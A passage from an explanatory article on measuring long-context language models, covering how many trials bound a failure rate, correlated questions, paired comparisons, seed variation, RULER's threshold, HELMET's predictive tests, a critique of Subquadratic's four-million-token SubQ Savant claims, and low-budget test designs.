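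Bean and colleagues also recommend separately measuring any other skill a task requires. In their review, 21% of benchmarks required a specific output format, which can cause failures on its own. Running a long-context test without filler would show whether it has this problem.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model finds the needle in 20 out of 20 trials. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, known as the one-sided 95% upper bound:

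$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Correct answers in a row | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes 299 correct answers in a row. If one answer is wrong, it takes 473 trials.

For scores well away from 0% and 100%, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error, which for right-or-wrong answers is

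$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the share of correct answers. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. This formula gives an error of zero for a perfect score, however few trials there were, so a perfect score needs the bound above instead. Only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

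Both formulas assume that the trials are independent, but long-context tests often ask several questions about the same document. A model that misreads one novel may get all ten questions about it wrong. Suppose a test has 500 questions, ten on each of 50 documents, and the scores within a document have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as the simple formula implies, so the test is only as informative as 135 independent questions. In Miller's results for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

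Asking the same questions repeatedly doesn't make up for having too few of them. Fifteen answers about each of 20 needles make 300 answers, but still test only 20 needles. Miller recommends averaging the scores of the repeated answers to each question and computing the standard error from those averages. This reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from testing so few questions.

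Comparisons can be much more precise when both conditions use the same questions. Suppose a model answers 200 questions with the whole document and again with only the last 4,000 tokens, and scores 70% and 64%. If the evaluator treats these as separate samples, the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +15 points. But if the full document turned 16 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right answers into wrong ones, computing the difference question by question gives an interval of about 2 to 10 points, which is good evidence of a gain.

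Miller also recommends calculating in advance how large a difference a test can detect. If the distant text changes the result on 10% of questions, an evaluator needs about 300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain. Detecting a very large effect takes far fewer questions. Jain and Velingker used only 100 examples per synthetic condition, but the gap they found between clustered and scattered decoys was far too large to be sampling error.

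### Seeds and the longest distance passed

A model trained from scratch starts from random weights, which are set by a number called a seed. Testing one trained network on 10,000 strings measures its accuracy precisely, but provides little evidence about how another run of the same design would do. If four networks copy perfectly and a fifth is at the chance level of 12.5%, the average is 82.5%, a score none of them got. The paper should therefore report every run, though even five successes out of five are weak evidence about future runs.

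Each distance also needs its own interval, especially if the headline result is the longest distance passed. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time at every distance, and the pass mark is 18 out of 20. The model has a 21% chance of passing at any one distance. With ten distances, it has a 90% chance of passing at least once, and a 50% chance of passing at least one of the three longest. The longest distance passed could therefore be very long even though the model's true accuracy is below the 90% pass mark at every distance.

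Stopping at the first failure creates the opposite bias. A model that is right 95% of the time should pass at all ten distances, but it has a 54% chance of failing at least one of them by bad luck.

A better procedure is to use the sweep to choose a distance, then test that distance again on new examples. To make a claim about all ten distances at once, an evaluator can use a stricter bound for each. To show that the failure rates are below 1%, with an overall chance of false assurance of 5% or less, the model must give 528 correct answers in a row at each distance instead of 299.

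### How the threshold changes an effective length

The effective length that RULER reports depends on its threshold of 85.6%, as an invented curve shows:

| Total length | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 96% | 94% | 91% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 79% |

With RULER's threshold, the effective length is 64,000 tokens. It would be 16,000 with a threshold of 90% and 128,000 with one of 83%, so lowering the threshold from 90% to 83% makes the same model's effective length eight times longer.

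Sampling error has a similar effect on a curve this flat. With 500 independent questions at each length, the scores at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens have margins of error of about three points. All three intervals include 85.6%, so the true effective length could be anywhere from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

A model's effective length depends on whether the threshold is fixed or relative to the model's own score on short inputs. A model that scores 80% at every length has no effective length under RULER's fixed threshold, but under a relative threshold its effective length is the longest input tested. The fixed threshold is more useful for choosing a model, and the relative one for studying the effect of length. Publishing the score at every tested length lets readers apply either.

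### Which tests predict real use

In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of task, including summarising novels and legal documents, ranking search results, and answering questions with citations. For 35 of the models, they calculated the rank correlation between each synthetic test and the realistic tasks at 128,000 tokens, where 1 would mean identical rankings. No synthetic test averaged above 0.8. The original needle test was a weak predictor, partly because most models scored close to either 100% or zero. Needle tests with distractors were better predictors.

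Of the tests that are easy to run, question answering over retrieved passages was the best predictor. Yen and colleagues fill the input with Wikipedia passages that a search system ranks as relevant but that don't contain the answer, then insert the passage that does. For three of the four question sets, they place that passage at six evenly spaced positions. These tests also work on models not yet trained to follow instructions.

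Here are some of their scores at 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Needle test | Questions over retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B had nearly equal citation scores at 8,000 tokens (45.4 and 44.3), so a lack of general ability can't fully explain Llama's collapse at 128,000 tokens. The needle test showed no sign of this collapse.

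The correlations are weaker evidence about long-range ability. A generally stronger model tends to do better on any test, so scores on two tests could correlate even if neither required distant information. Evaluators who use questions about Wikipedia should also run a version without the answer passage.

Developers comparing versions of a single model may need a different benchmark. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues describe how the company Subquadratic chose among versions of a long-context model. Versions with higher MRCR scores were not consistently better in the company's own trials with code, contracts and sets of documents, and some were worse. RULER scores matched those trials more often. This is compatible with Yen and colleagues' finding that the RULER average was a mediocre guide to the ranking of 35 different models. The evidence from Subquadratic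 is weak, though, because team members scored the trials and the report doesn't give the results.

### A four-million-token claim

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2 December 2026) announces a model with a four-million-token window and claims "reliable retrieval" across all of it. The main evidence is an average score of 92.6% on RULER's 13 tasks at that length.

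The announcement also reports that the model starts to answer a four-million-token input after 45 seconds, so it almost certainly accepts inputs of that length.

Savant's RULER average of 92.6% is also good evidence that it retrieves information from far back. Even with perfect scores on the five other tasks, it would need to average 88% on the eight needle tasks to reach that figure. A model limited to the last million tokens would find only about a quarter of evenly spread needles.

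Several things are missing from the published benchmark table:

- **Scores by task.** A model that was perfect on twelve tasks and scored 3.8% on the thirteenth would also average 92.6%. The earlier SubQ model made most of its RULER errors on tasks that involve counting words across the whole input, so an uneven result is plausible.
- **Scores by length.** One point can't show whether accuracy is stable or falling, or separate the effect of distance from that of total length.
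- **The number of questions and an interval.** Without these, readers can't tell how precise the 92.6% is.
- **A run without the source.** Two of the RULER tasks use ordinary questions about documents, some of which a model might answer from general knowledge.
- **A comparison model.** The table has no rival scores at four million tokens, which is understandable because the rivals' windows hold one million. Subquadratic could compare them at one million, or let a rival search the four million tokens as files.
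- **Real data at that length.** Savant scored 84.5% on AA-LCR, whose inputs average about 100,000 tokens, and 68% on LongBench v2, where a single average covers inputs from 8,000 to 2 million.

Savant's lead on AA-LCR is also too small to mean much. GPT-6 Luna scored 84.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 82.2%. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of at least five points, even though Subquadratic averaged three runs. Results for each question could narrow the margin of error on the differences between models.

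The announcement says that Savant trained on "multi-million-token sequences", which doesn't show whether four million tokens is length extrapolation. Ramirez and colleagues report that they trained the earlier model mostly at one million tokens and never above two million. They then tested it with 50 needles at each test length, and it found all 50 at one and two million and 49 at both six and twelve million.

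This is impressive length extrapolation for a single item. But a score of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, and 49 out of 50 with a rate of up to 9.1%, so accuracy may not decline with length or may decline substantially. One figure caption in the report gives 100% for all four lengths, although the text gives 98% for the longest two.

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reports that the data company Appen independently verified the model's results. This is useful evidence that the scores are accurate, but it can't replace a missing control. Ramirez and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments and used RULER to guide development, so selection may have somewhat inflated the RULER score of the version they chose. If the company developed Savant the same way, a test not used in development would be more convincing.

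Overall, the evidence supports the claim that Savant can find small pieces of information in four million tokens, but not yet the broader claim that it can reason over a whole code base or archive of that size.

### What a small group can afford

Many researchers couldn't afford to meet all ten requirements. Ramirez and colleagues write that long-context training with full attention is so expensive that most teams get only a handful of attempts. Comparing three designs at four learning rates, with five seeds for each combination, takes 60 training runs. Training a separate model for each of six distances raises this to 360.

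Testing finished models can also be expensive. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* page lists input prices of $0.10 per million tokens for Savant and $2.00 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Running 300 prompts of one million tokens for each of 12 combinations of distance, length and load would cost $360 with Savant and $7,200 with Sonnet, excluding output charges.

This is a good reason to run fewer conditions, but not to omit the baselines. Calculating the chance level takes minutes, and stating the training lengths and the number of trials requires no extra runs. A group that trains its own models can also use mixed distances, which keeps the comparison above at 60 runs. Three learning rates and three seeds would require nine runs for each design.

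For a finished model, the cheapest set of tests worth running uses about 300 questions over retrieved passages, with a total length of 128,000 tokens. The group runs every question three times:

- with the answer passage near the end, as a positive control
- with the answer passage near the start, to test a long distance
- with another distractor in place of the answer passage, as a negative control

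This takes about 115 million input tokens and would cost about $12 with Savant or $230 with Sonnet 5.5. The total length and the load stay the same when the passage moves, and the retrieved passages serve as informative filler and distractors. If few answers change, pairing the scores by question makes it possible to detect a difference of about five points.

Suppose each question needs only one passage, and the model scores 74% with that passage near the end of the input, 72% with it near the start, and 31% without it. The passage clearly helps at both distances, and any effect of distance is probably small. But these scores wouldn't support a claim about questions that need several passages, or about inputs of a million tokens.
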